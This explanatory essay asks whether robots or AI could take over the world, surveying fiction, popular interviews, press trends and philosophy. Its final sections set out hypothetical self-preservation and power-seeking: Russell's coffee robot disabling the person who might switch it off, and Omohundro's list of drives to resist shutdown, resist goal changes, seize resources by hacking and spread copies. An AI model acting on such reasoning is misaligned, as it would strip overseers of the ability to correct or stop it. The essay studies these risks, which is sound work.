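# Could robots take over the world? Sentience, self-replication and the fear of losing control in popular writing

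## What do people mean by robots taking over the world?

Robots taking over the world is a familiar theme in science fiction and popular writing about technology. In the usual story, a machine becomes aware of itself, starts to think for itself, makes more machines and escapes human control. Magazines ask researchers about it when a robot film comes out, universities ask their professors, and schoolchildren ask scientists. "Robot" in this writing often means any artificial intelligence (AI), with or without a body, and a British survey found that a quarter of people took AI to mean robots. Mulgan (2026), who does not own a robot, remarks in *Robots are questions as well as answers* that robots have been about to take over for as long as he can remember. More than four million of them now work in industry.

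Four examples show how people ask and answer the question: a magazine feature from 2004, a magazine article from 2010, a university interview from 2013, and a set of schoolchildren's questions from 2013 to 2018. They are not a representative sample of the genre, so they cannot show how common any of these views is.

### From a film plot to a chain of steps

Popular Science's *Could Robots Take Over the World?* appeared in 2004 to accompany the film *I, Robot*. In the film, set in 2035, people trust robots because each one has the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his stories: a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. A central computer reinterprets the laws and concludes that the best way to protect people is to rule them. Sonny, a robot designed to learn through experience and emotion, opposes the computer,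 which is strictly logical.

The researchers in the article worried more about robots' autonomy than about whether they could feel. A useful robot has to make its own decisions, which means it can disobey. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher, imagined "sanity checks" that would test every command against a large, updatable set of laws. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, asked what would stop intelligent robots from rewiring themselves so that the safeguards failed. Rosalind Picard of MIT thought the fear was premature and said people could always pull the plug.

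Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness*, from June 2010, has the fuller story. Its steps, put in order, run like this:

1. People give machines harder tasks. Nobody can foresee every problem, so the machines need more autonomy.
2. The machines get better at learning how to learn, which Hod Lipson, an engineer at Cornell, thought "leads down the path to consciousness and self-awareness."
3. A machine that understands its own existence and construction designs an improvement to itself.
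4. Each generation produces a better one without human help, and a generation may last only a few hours.
5. People find themselves sharing the planet with a superintelligence they cannot control.

Will Wright, who created the Sims games, summarized the middle of this scenario by saying that self-awareness leads to self-replication, which leads to better machines made without humans. A few sentences earlier, he had said that self-awareness would lead to self-improvement. Self-replication only produces more machines of the same kind, so making better ones also takes design work. Self-awareness alone isn't enough for either. Most adults, for example, know that they exist and roughly how a heart works, but very few could design a better heart.

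The article includes dissenting views. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician, replied that machines follow their programming, and that a properly programmed machine will not acquire "some supernatural power." He made an exception for a weapon that somebody secretly made more intelligent. The futurist Ray Kurzweil rejected the picture of an alien invasion but agreed that self-improving machines would evolve beyond people's ability to control or even understand them.

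The University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, from July 2013, put the question to three academics. Martin Rees, a cosmologist, attributed the idea that robots will take over and create "even more sophisticated progeny" to believers in the singularity, the supposed moment when machine progress escapes human control. He also described a worry that the computer networks people depend on might behave like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare. Daniel Wolpert, a bioengineer, pointed out that computer viruses already replicate themselves, although a malicious human supplies the real intelligence. He thought it reasonable to be concerned about robots that design more advanced robots, and did not mention self-awareness as a reason for that concern. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist, traced the fear of robots to people's fear of each other.

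Schoolchildren put the question more bluntly. On the British websites I'm a Scientist and I'm an Engineer, pupils write to working researchers, who answer in a few lines. Some pupils link robot minds to a takeover in the question itself, as one did in *Will robots ever have self-functioning brains and take over the world?* (Skelton and Langley-Evans, 2013). In *is there a chance that robots could be more intelligent then humans* (Rhodes and Olivares del Campo, 2016), nine pupils asked whether such robots might become dominant over us. Darren Rhodes recognised the plot of the Terminator films, but he still expected a robot to become conscious eventually. He imagined a "safe-key" for shutting it down, then wondered whether it would be ethical to build one into a conscious being.

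Iulia Motoc, one of the engineers who replied in Duncan and Motoc (2017), *Do you think robots will ever take over the world?*, argued that nobody can build a human mind because nobody understands it, and that machines that cannot think like us cannot control us.

A thought experiment about pencils is a stronger objection to Wright's chain of steps. In *When do you think robots will take over the world ??*, Lawrie, Andreoletti and Barrett (2016) differed on whether a machine has to want anything. Jim Barrett thought robots were a long way from being able to think enough to want the world. Scott Lawrie described a robot with orders to make pencils, which runs out of material and cuts down all the trees because nobody told it when to stop. This robot need not be aware of itself, disobey anyone or build a successor. The example does not show that anyone could build such a machine, but it does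 show that a story about machines getting out of control can leave out most of Wright's steps.

| Step in the 2010 chain | Popular Science, 2004 | University of Cambridge, 2013 | Children's questions, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Central: a robot that decides can disobey | Rees: a network might have goals of its own | Skelton fears it in armed robots; others reply that robots only do what people program |
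| Self-awareness | Absent | Absent, unless Rees's network "with a mind of its own" counts | Rhodes expects it; Motoc rejects it |
| Self-replication | Absent | Wolpert: viruses already do it | Absent |
| Better machines without humans | Only as robots rewiring themselves | Wolpert shares the concern; Rees leaves it to others | Siobhan Duncan rejects it: no robot will be cleverer than its designers |
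| Escape from control | The film's plot; Picard would pull the plug | Richardson: no machine has yet risen up | Several scientists rely on off switches or built-in rules |

Only the 2010 article has every link. Self-replication, which Wright put at the centre, hardly appears anywhere else.

### What "take over" can mean

People also disagree about how the story ends. In films, it usually ends in armed revolt. Larry Greenemeier, who wrote the Scientific American article, joked that if *The Terminator* is right, people will know machines have become self-aware when the machines suddenly wage war.

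Rule by a central computer need not involve a war. In *I, Robot*, the computer means to protect people. *Is it possible for robotics to overpower humans?* (Johns and Dhir, 2014) offered pupils a scenario in which a computer decides that humans are not logical or efficient enough. In *what is the possibility of (in the future) the world being taken* (Yehudi, Wilson and Harrington, 2017), Yo Yehudi imagined helpful AIs that manage traffic and flight patterns and then expand into other functions of government.

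For many of the scientists, taking over means taking jobs. Sometimes it means dependence, where machines do so much that people can't manage without them. The engineer Katie Pavey told Motoc's questioner that without robots people could not make cars, package food or pick out online shopping orders, and suggested that robots may already have taken over. In Lazenby and Taylor (2013), *Do you think robots will take over the world?*, Edward Taylor expected people to rely on machines completely one day but still thought machines would never run the world. Oli Wilson, in the same thread as Yehudi, described a more serious form of dependence, in which algorithms decide who gets a loan or a job interview, or who goes to prison.

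Scientists answering children's questions about a robot takeover often start by discussing a revolt and end by discussing job losses. The clearest example is *Will robots take over the world* (Alcorn, Grossman and Wilson, 2018), in which Alyssa Alcorn first explained that a robot built to assemble cars cannot escape the building on an immensely long extension cord and start ripping up other buildings. She then said robots are much more likely to take over "in a more metaphorical sense," by replacing human jobs and destabilising the economy, and Freya Wilson agreed. In *Do you think robots could eventually take over the world* (McCue, McCoustra and Keddie, 2018), Martin McCoustra moved from off switches to unemployment in two sentences, and compared the coming job losses to the closing of the mines and shipyards.

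The answer can change from no to yes depending on what "take over the world" means. In *Will robots take over the world one day?* (Sutton, Kissick and colleagues, 2017), Lucy Kissick answered a pupil with an emphatic yes, provided that the pupil meant robots taking most of our jobs. Hannah Sargeant told the same pupil that all robots must follow Asimov's Three Laws, although those laws come from fiction.

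The earlier answers mostly focus on the films. Christensen and Tomlinson (2013), in *will robots ever take over the world*, hoped that people had learned enough from science fiction to keep robots "stupid" or to build in fail-safes, and neither mentioned jobs. In *Do you believe that robots could take over the world* (Shah, 2016), the pupil's question included jobs, though these exchanges are too few to establish a trend. More recently, the pupil in *will AI take over the world* (Potterill, 2026) asked about AI instead of robots. Potterill still began by ruling out Skynet, the rebel computer system of the Terminator films, before discussing AI's energy use.

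Changing the subject to jobs makes sense because a pupil can do something about job prospects, and McCoustra recommended good qualifications. But it leaves the original question only partly answered. The extension cord argument depends on robots having bodies, so it does not apply to software that needs none. Alcorn seems to have seen this, since she added that algorithms worried her more. Losing jobs to machines is also not a *takeover* in the strict sense, which is machines gaining lasting power over human affairs against people's will, by force or by other means. An employer who buys a robot has lost no power to it. Dependence is a harder case, because people may enter into it willingly and later find that they cannot get out.

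### The words in the argument

A *robot* is a machine with a body that senses and acts. The international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that can move about, handle things or position them. Robot vacuum cleaners and the machines Skynet commands meet this definition, but Skynet itself does not because it is software.

An *AI agent* is software that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with or without a body. For example, an agent asked to move a dental appointment might email the dentist, check its owner's calendar and enter the new time. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. Agents differ in how much they do alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) includes only systems that can perform most tasks independently, though they may still rely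 on a person for critical decisions.

That independence is called *autonomy*, which ordinarily means acting without step-by-step human direction. A robot lawnmower that steers round a flowerbed has it. In a stronger sense, autonomy means acting on goals nobody gave, as the mower would if it decided to let the grass grow. Popular writing shifts from one sense to the other and tends to assume that autonomy grows with ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead treats autonomy as a design choice, since developers can let the same model with the same tools act alone or keep the user closely involved.

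People also use three other words interchangeably. *Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, as a dog does when somebody treads on its paw. *Consciousness* is having any subjective experience, even a neutral one such as seeing a blue wall. *Self-awareness* is having a working model of oneself, which may or may not come with experience. A phone that tracks its battery and dims its screen has a little self-awareness, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. Lipson treated consciousness and self-awareness as the same thing, but the rest of the 2010 chain needs only a machine that understands how it is built. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* lacked even the self-model they needed to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them, though this is not evidence either way about whether they feel.

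In *self-replication*, a machine or program makes a working copy of itself that can do the same, like a computer virus that spreads from one laptop to the next. In *self-improvement*, a machine designs a better version of itself, somewhat like a student who finds a better way to study and then uses it to learn faster.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. It can happen without the system taking over, just as a driver can lose control of a car when the accelerator jams. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The paper also reports a scale that runs from minor deviations, which people can easily interrupt, to severe, persistent harm.

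Two of the popular endings have counterparts in this literature. In *active* loss of control, a less dramatic version of the revolt, a system works around or opposes human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, which corresponds to dependence, people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss of control out of their assessment.

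*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists possible sources of the risk. These include self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems, much as in Wright's chain, along with deception and resistance to having goals changed. The list also includes "self-reasoning", but not consciousness or sentience.

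## Where does the story of machines taking over come from?

The story is more than a century older than the film *The Terminator*. In its first version, people lose control without any revolt. Later writers added manufactured workers who rebel, machines that design new machines, and computers that follow an order too well.

The fear of created beings goes back further. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because he fears the pair would breed a race that threatened humanity. His creature is made of flesh rather than machinery, but he already worries about self-replication.

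### Butler's successors

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863 as a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter applied the idea of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler argued that machines, from the lever to the giant steamship Great Eastern, had developed far faster than animals or plants. In his view, usefulness to people played the role of natural selection, and with each improvement people gave machines more of the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day serve them as intellect serves us.

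Butler's machines take over without rebelling, because people come to depend on them. People feed, tend and repair the machines until humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to build new ones. He also imagined their minds as perfectly calm, with no greed, jealousy or ambition, so anger could not set off the takeover. A takeover through dependence is close to what researchers now call passive loss of control.

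The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler wrote that if people cannot give up their machines, they are already slaves. But depending on something is different from being ruled by it. People also depend on wheat, for example, and few would say that it rules them.

Butler enlarged the letter in 1865, as he recalled in a preface to *Erewhon*, and the idea ended up in that novel in 1872. Its narrator visits a country that has banned machinery and translates the treatise behind the ban, *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise does discuss consciousness. The earth was once a hot ball of rock on which no observer would have expected minds to appear, and yet they appeared. Its writer then offers two possibilities:

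- Simple things such as plants have some consciousness, in which case the more advanced machines may have the beginnings of it too.
- Plants have none, in which case conscious humans descended from unconscious things, and conscious machines could do the same.

These possibilities remove one reason for ruling out machine consciousness, but they don't show that a machine will become conscious. The writer fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, which people cannot match, rather than any existing machine. He wants to destroy the most advanced ones while they are still harmless. He also considers whether human moral influence could keep machines in check, and concludes that it will never be safe to trust a machine's moral sense very far.

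E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, gave the theme of dependence a different ending in "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live underground, and a global Machine meets all their bodily needs. When the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, the Machine fails and their world collapses.

### The revolt of the robots

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot", which comes from a Slavic word for forced labour. In the play, a factory grows robots from an artificial living substance instead of building them from metal, and sells them as the cheapest possible workers. To keep the cost down, their designer left out everything a worker does not need, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano.

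The trouble begins when Helena Glory, who pities the robots, persuades Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, to make them more human. She hopes that they will then understand people and not hate them. Gall secretly changes what he calls the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. One of these, Radius, smashes some statues and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people." He flinches when Gall pricks him with a needle. When Gall threatens him with the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots, his heart flutters like a frightened man's.

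While they wait for the robots to attack, the characters disagree about whether feeling caused the revolt. Gall blames himself for altering some of the robots. Busman, who is busy with the company's accounts, points out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He thinks the mistake was making so many robots that they were bound to become stronger than people, which the company did because customers kept ordering them. Alquist, the builder, blames greed. People had also given the robots guns, first to use against American workers who smashed the robots that had replaced them. Governments later bought robots as soldiers.

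Busman is right that a few hundred angry robots could not have beaten humanity alone. But a few hundred may be enough to lead millions who already have weapons, which is how the synopsis printed with the English text explains the revolt. The leaders rebel because they have feelings, and they are able to because of decisions humans made.

The victory is also a disaster for the robots. They wear out after about twenty years and cannot reproduce, and Helena has burned the only instructions for making more. They kill everyone except Alquist, who cannot work out the lost formula. At the end, two humanised robots, a man and a woman, seem ready to start again as a new Adam and Eve. According to Seton Hill University's page on the play, the English translator, Paul Selver, merged two robot characters into one and considerably toned down the ending, so details in his version may differ from the original.

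### Machines that design their offspring

Unlike Čapek's robots, which lacked the formula they needed, the machines in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" need nothing from people. The first part of the story appeared in the American magazine Weird Tales in September 1929, according to HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots*. The book chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of fiction about self-reproducing machines, describes it as perhaps the first American pulp story of its type. The machines service themselves, reproduce, and design their own young. They take over completely, and humanity dies out. Fowler Wright presented this as the next stage of evolution, which only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented.

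This is most of the chain that the game designer Will Wright described in 2010, but it does not start with self-awareness.

Other writers gave machines the same abilities but ended their stories very differently. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and self-designing machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design better and better successors to fight the invaders, and the last one wins, but no humans survive. In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of another planet tell a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they can no longer look after themselves, so it leaves for their own good. In Philip K. Dick's much grimmer "Second Variety" (1953), people at war design killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves, and leave them to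 run on their own once they become too dangerous to approach. The robots then develop new models that look human.

A machine's ability to build a better successor does not determine what the successor will do. In Campbell's stories, the machines protect people or give up their power, while Dick's robots kill people, as their designers intended.

### Asimov and the obedient machine

According to Encyclopedia.com's guide to *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov grew bored with stories about robots that destroy their creators and began writing a different kind of robot story in 1940. He later called the fear behind the older stories the "Frankenstein complex". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* traces the term to "Little Lost Robot" (1947) and defines it as the fear that a created being will punish its maker, extended from Frankenstein's creature to machines.

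Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, set out in the story "Runaround" (1942), were supposed to make a robot revolt impossible. But the First Law, in the wording that Roger Clarke quotes, also covers harm that a robot allows "through inaction." A robot could avoid hurting people by doing nothing, but a duty to prevent harm gives it a reason to interfere.

Asimov followed that reason to its conclusion in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). As Deseret News (2026) retells it, supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052 and have ended famine and unemployment, but they seem to be making mistakes. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole instead of to individuals, and cause minor economic disturbances to remove their human opponents from powerful positions. When the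 politician Stephen Byerley worries that people have lost control of their future, the robot expert Susan Calvin replies that people were always subject to forces beyond them.

The Machines in this story rule because they obey the law as they understand it, not because they rebel. The 2004 film *I, Robot* uses the same reinterpretation of the law but adds a violent uprising, the kind of plot that had bored Asimov.

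Jack Williamson had already published a darker version, "With Folded Hands", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates to July 1947. Its robots have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Almost anything people do carries some risk of injury, so the robots let them do almost nothing, and drug anyone who is unhappy into contentment.

### Computers on screen

From the 1960s, the machine in charge was often a computer without a body. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States builds a defence computer to prevent war. In the film, it joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and they take control of the world, because a world that obeys them cannot go to war. Its makers secretly try to regain control, and Colossus kills people until they stop. The order to prevent war was reasonable, but it did not account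 for how much freedom people wanted to keep.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), takes over only one spaceship. HAL starts behaving erratically, possibly because it has to keep the purpose of the mission secret from the crew. When the crew discuss disconnecting it, HAL concludes that they are endangering the mission and kills most of them. The film leaves open whether HAL has feelings. One astronaut says nobody can truthfully answer that question, but when he later disconnects HAL, it says it is afraid.

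*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels made Skynet, a military computer, the best-known machine rebel. The first film explains only that the computer "got smart" and decided that all people were a threat. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives the fuller account that many people remember, in which Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Even in this version, self-awareness is only part of the explanation, along with the attempted shutdown and the earlier decision to give Skynet control of nuclear weapons.

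In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have won a war against humans and use them as batteries. The rebel leader Morpheus describes the first AI as a single consciousness that produced a race of machines. He says nobody knows whether humans or machines struck first.

### Is awakening always the cause?

These works explain machine takeovers in more than one way, though people often assume that in science fiction the cause is always a machine that becomes sentient and turns on its makers.

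| Work | What sets off the takeover | Do the machines feel? |
|---|---|---|
| "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) | People depend on machines that keep improving | They have calm minds without painful feelings |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Feeling, helped by weapons and numbers | A few hundred do |
| "Automata" (1929) | Machines reproduce and design their offspring | Not part of the cause |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | An order to guard people from harm | Not part of the cause |
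| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Reasoning from the First Law | Not part of the cause |
| *Colossus* (1966) | An order to prevent war | Not part of the cause |
| *2001* (1968) | Possibly a secret order, then the threat of disconnection | Left open |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Self-awareness, then an attempt to switch Skynet off | Skynet is self-aware; feeling is unclear |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Unknown | The first AI is conscious |

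Machines that become sentient are fairly common in fiction. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), a worldwide telephone network becomes a new intelligence, and every phone rings at once. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), military computers become sentient, join together and kill nearly everyone. Other computers wake up without turning on people. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike wakes up as people add more and more hardware to it, befriends its technician and helps the Moon's prisoners win their freedom.

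So in fiction, a takeover and an awakening can each happen without the other. A list of famous works cannot show which cause of takeover is most common in science fiction as a whole. People probably remember awakenings because a machine becoming conscious makes a better scene than a century of growing dependence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good story bias" for this tendency to pay more attention to futures that would make a good plot.

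### From fiction to forecasts

Turing (1951) turned Butler's idea into a prediction about real computers in a Manchester lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He asked listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines, he argued, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers." They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

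*Erewhon* is an odd book to cite for this, because its people ban their machines before any takeover can happen. Turing explained why machines might become cleverer than people, but not why cleverer machines would end up in control. His argument did not depend on machines feeling anything. In a radio talk the same year, he considered switching off the power "at strategic moments" to keep machines under control, and thought people would feel humbled even if it worked. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote."

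Historians disagree about how serious Turing was. Some treat these remarks as light comedy, while others read them as satire of intellectuals who thought that no machine could replace them. The lecture gives some support to the satirical reading, since Turing predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that they would, and he welcomed the prospect. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, began his Scientific American article with the limits of the human body. Medicine had raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which seemed to be around 115 years. He therefore expected people to replace worn-out organs with artificial ones, then parts of the brain, and finally the whole brain, using machinery built atom by atom. By then people would have become machines, so distinguishing "us" from "them"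 would make little sense. Minsky called the robots our "mind-children," a phrase he borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

He dismissed the objection that machines lack some vital ingredient such as sentience or a soul, and wrote that every supposed proof of this is circular. Human thought has many ingredients, and the machines of his day lacked dozens or hundreds of them.

Minsky's answer works best for people who want to become machines, because a future they choose is not a takeover in the strict sense. But when he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to think that human lives were already long enough. Those people would share the planet with minds that might think a million times faster, and calling such minds their children would not give the remaining humans any say in what happened. For them, Minsky's future could be a takeover.

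Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted that machines would take over, leading to human slavery, "human farms" and perhaps human pets. He made the case in his book *March of the Machines*, published in March 1997, and summarised it the next day in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that humans dominate the earth because they are its most intelligent creatures, rather than its strongest or fastest, and that machines would become more intelligent still, even if they were never conscious in the way humans are. Military rivals would have to give their machines more and more freedom, because the side with the smarter system would win. By then people would depend on the machines too much to switch them off, which Warwick thought was already true of the internet.

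The argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence to domination. People dominate other animals partly because evolution gave them appetites and rivalries, which a machine might not have. Warwick's book partly answers this by arguing that, among machines that can modify themselves, those that drift towards a will to survive will be harder to turn off and so will outlast the others. That would explain why a machine might resist being shut down, but not why it would want to keep humans on farms. The reviewer John Durant also pointed out that Warwick treated machines as people when he suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him who was the better player.

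His timing was also uncertain. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines* suggested that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, which did not happen. The Independent reported that he expected a computer with some human thinking abilities within fifty years and thought a takeover was possible by the end of the following century.

By this time, films and forecasts were helping to publicize each other. The publisher promised to show how the Terminator "could become reality." Salon (1999) began an article about Warwick with the plot of *The Matrix*, dismissed it as Hollywood science fiction, and then gave his view that it was not.

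### Thirty years in the New York Times

Newspapers also picked up the fear. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured how often it appeared in the New York Times. They searched more than three million articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it contained. One concern was losing control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that contained each concern.

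The share of each year's AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study, so the rise was not just a result of more articles about AI. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

However, the tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control across the entire period. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one of the three workers ticked it, because stricter rules missed too many. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were mistakes. A tick also shows only that a paragraph raised the idea, so a journalist who mentioned Skynet to mock it could have added to the total.

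Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, an online discussion site. Fear of losing control rose there too. This makes it less likely that the trend came from a few journalists at one newspaper, although the program learned to identify that fear from the same newspaper's articles.

The results do not settle whether fiction caused the rise. The newspaper's use of "science fiction" as a keyword for AI articles peaked in the early 1990s, long before fear of losing control did, but the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction grew over the period. The later articles that Fast and Horvitz quote are about real people who were worried, including computer scientists who debated in 2009 whether to limit their own research, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in 2015. The data end in 2016, more than six years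 before ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject.

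## Would a machine have to be sentient to take over?

A machine would probably not have to be sentient to take over. It could work towards a goal without feeling anything, and staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Sentience could matter less directly, for example if it made machines kinder or if high intelligence depended on it. But knowing whether a machine has feelings is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

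### "Only a being that feels can want"

The belief that only a sentient machine could take over rests on two claims: only a being that feels can want anything, and only a being that wants something would seize power. Both are plausible. People eat because hunger is unpleasant, and history's tyrants wanted to rule. A thermostat turns the heating on, but nobody thinks it wants to be warm.

The philosopher John Searle gave these claims their best-known defence. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers may be perfect, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. In 2014 he applied this argument to takeovers in a review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer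 Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency." Searle agreed that a person could program robots to kill, but he argued that a computer could not set out to destroy people from malice, because without consciousness the malice would not be real.

Francis Heylighen, a researcher in Brussels, makes a more biological argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). A living thing must keep repairing and rebuilding itself or die. Natural selection gave organisms a drive to do this, and signals of what helps or harms them, such as pain and thirst. Competition for food and mates added a drive to dominate. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, has no body to keep alive, and Heylighen argues that it would stop if its electricity failed. He concludes that such systems have neither feelings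 nor any wish for power. In his account, both come from being alive, and feelings don't cause the wish for power.

Some people who believe a machine would have to be sentient to take over find this reassuring, because they reason that machines don't feel, so they don't want anything and are no danger. Others find it alarming, because they think machines are harmless tools only until one becomes conscious. LBC, a British radio station, came close to this second view in its summary of an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Mindplex's *AI could be already conscious, says Geoffrey Hinton* (2025) quotes LBC's summary, which said that AIs "had developed consciousness – and could one day take over the world."

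The two camps disagree about whether machines will ever feel anything, but both assume that feeling is what would make a machine dangerous. The alarmed camp also has to assume that a machine with feelings would want power, yet cows have feelings and show no sign of wanting power.

### Goals without feelings

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who worried in 2004 about robots rewiring themselves, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger depends on a machine's "competence, not consciousness." He asks readers to imagine examining a computer program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan that ends in the destruction of the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. They then learn that running the program also creates a conscious mind. Russell points out that this should not change their prediction, because they made it by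 reading the code.

Likewise, the readers would have no reason to relax if they learned that the program felt nothing. But the thought experiment doesn't show that anyone could write such a program, or that a program could be that capable without being conscious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compare machine intelligence to a robot arm in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human arm needs blood to work, but a robot arm does not, because it lifts things in a different way. Likewise, consciousness may be an important part of how humans plan and solve problems, while a machine may do the same work without it. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and their best guess is that superintelligence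 does not require conscious experience. They add that their argument about the danger does not depend on this guess.

An analogy can show only that something is possible. Machines can fly without feathers, but nobody has yet built one that digests food without chemistry, and thinking could be like either one.

Searle's objection was about motivation, so a machine's ability does not settle the matter. The usual reply is to define a goal as what a system reliably brings about, even when circumstances change. A ball rolling to the bottom of a hill does not meet this definition, because a fence halfway down would stop it. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for longer when it senses that the sugar around it is increasing, and tumbles and tries another direction when the sugar is decreasing. It has no brain, but it tends to find sugar from wherever it starts, so in this sense sugar is its goal.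 Winning is a chess program's goal in the same sense, because the program finds a way to win against many different opponents.

Searle could answer that these are not real desires. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, accepts this for the sake of argument. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he calls them "z-desires", after the zombies that philosophers imagine, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A chess program that adjusts itself by playing many games against itself may develop a strong tendency to line up both rooks in the same column, although no programmer told it to. According to Searle, the program doesn't really desire this, but its opponent still has to respond to the rooks. Häggström thinks a z-desire to wipe out humanity would likewise have the same effects as a real one.

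But his chess program develops new aims only on the board, and it never forms a plan about the people who own the computer. Explaining how a harmless task could lead to a conflict with people requires another argument.

### How fetching coffee can lead to conflict

That argument is about *instrumental goals*, which are things worth having because they help with almost any other aim. Money is a human example, because it is useful whether a person wants to sail round the world or breed spaniels.

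In a 2019 Facebook discussion, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody nearby might switch it off before it finishes, and it has a button that switches off that person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, and there is a chance *p* that the person switches the robot off first. If the robot ignores the button, it earns 1 − *p* points on average. If the button always works and pressing it loses no points, the robot earns 1 point by pressing it. So a robot that chooses whatever earns the most points on average will press the button whenever *p* is more than zero. Even if *p* is only 1 in 100, ignoring the button lowers the average to 0.99 points.

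This robot protects itself only because it can't fetch coffee when it is switched off. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, and it does not hate the person.

The sum also shows how to prevent the problem. If the robot loses *c* points for pressing the button, it presses only when *c* is less than *p*. A penalty of 1,000 points for harming someone would therefore keep the person safe from the button. But the robot might still lock the kitchen door or hide its off switch, unless it lost points for those too.

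Omohundro (2008) had already made a similar argument about a robot that plays chess, and he developed it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. Several other aims follow from that one:

| Instrumental goal | How it helps the robot win at chess | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | It can't win games while it is off | Stop anyone who keeps trying to unplug it |
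| Keeping the same goal | If it also had to play checkers, it would play less chess | Resist changes to its program |
| Getting resources | Money buys chess books and computing power | Break into other computers or rob banks |
| Copying itself | More copies can play more games, and losing one matters less | Spread copies to different places |
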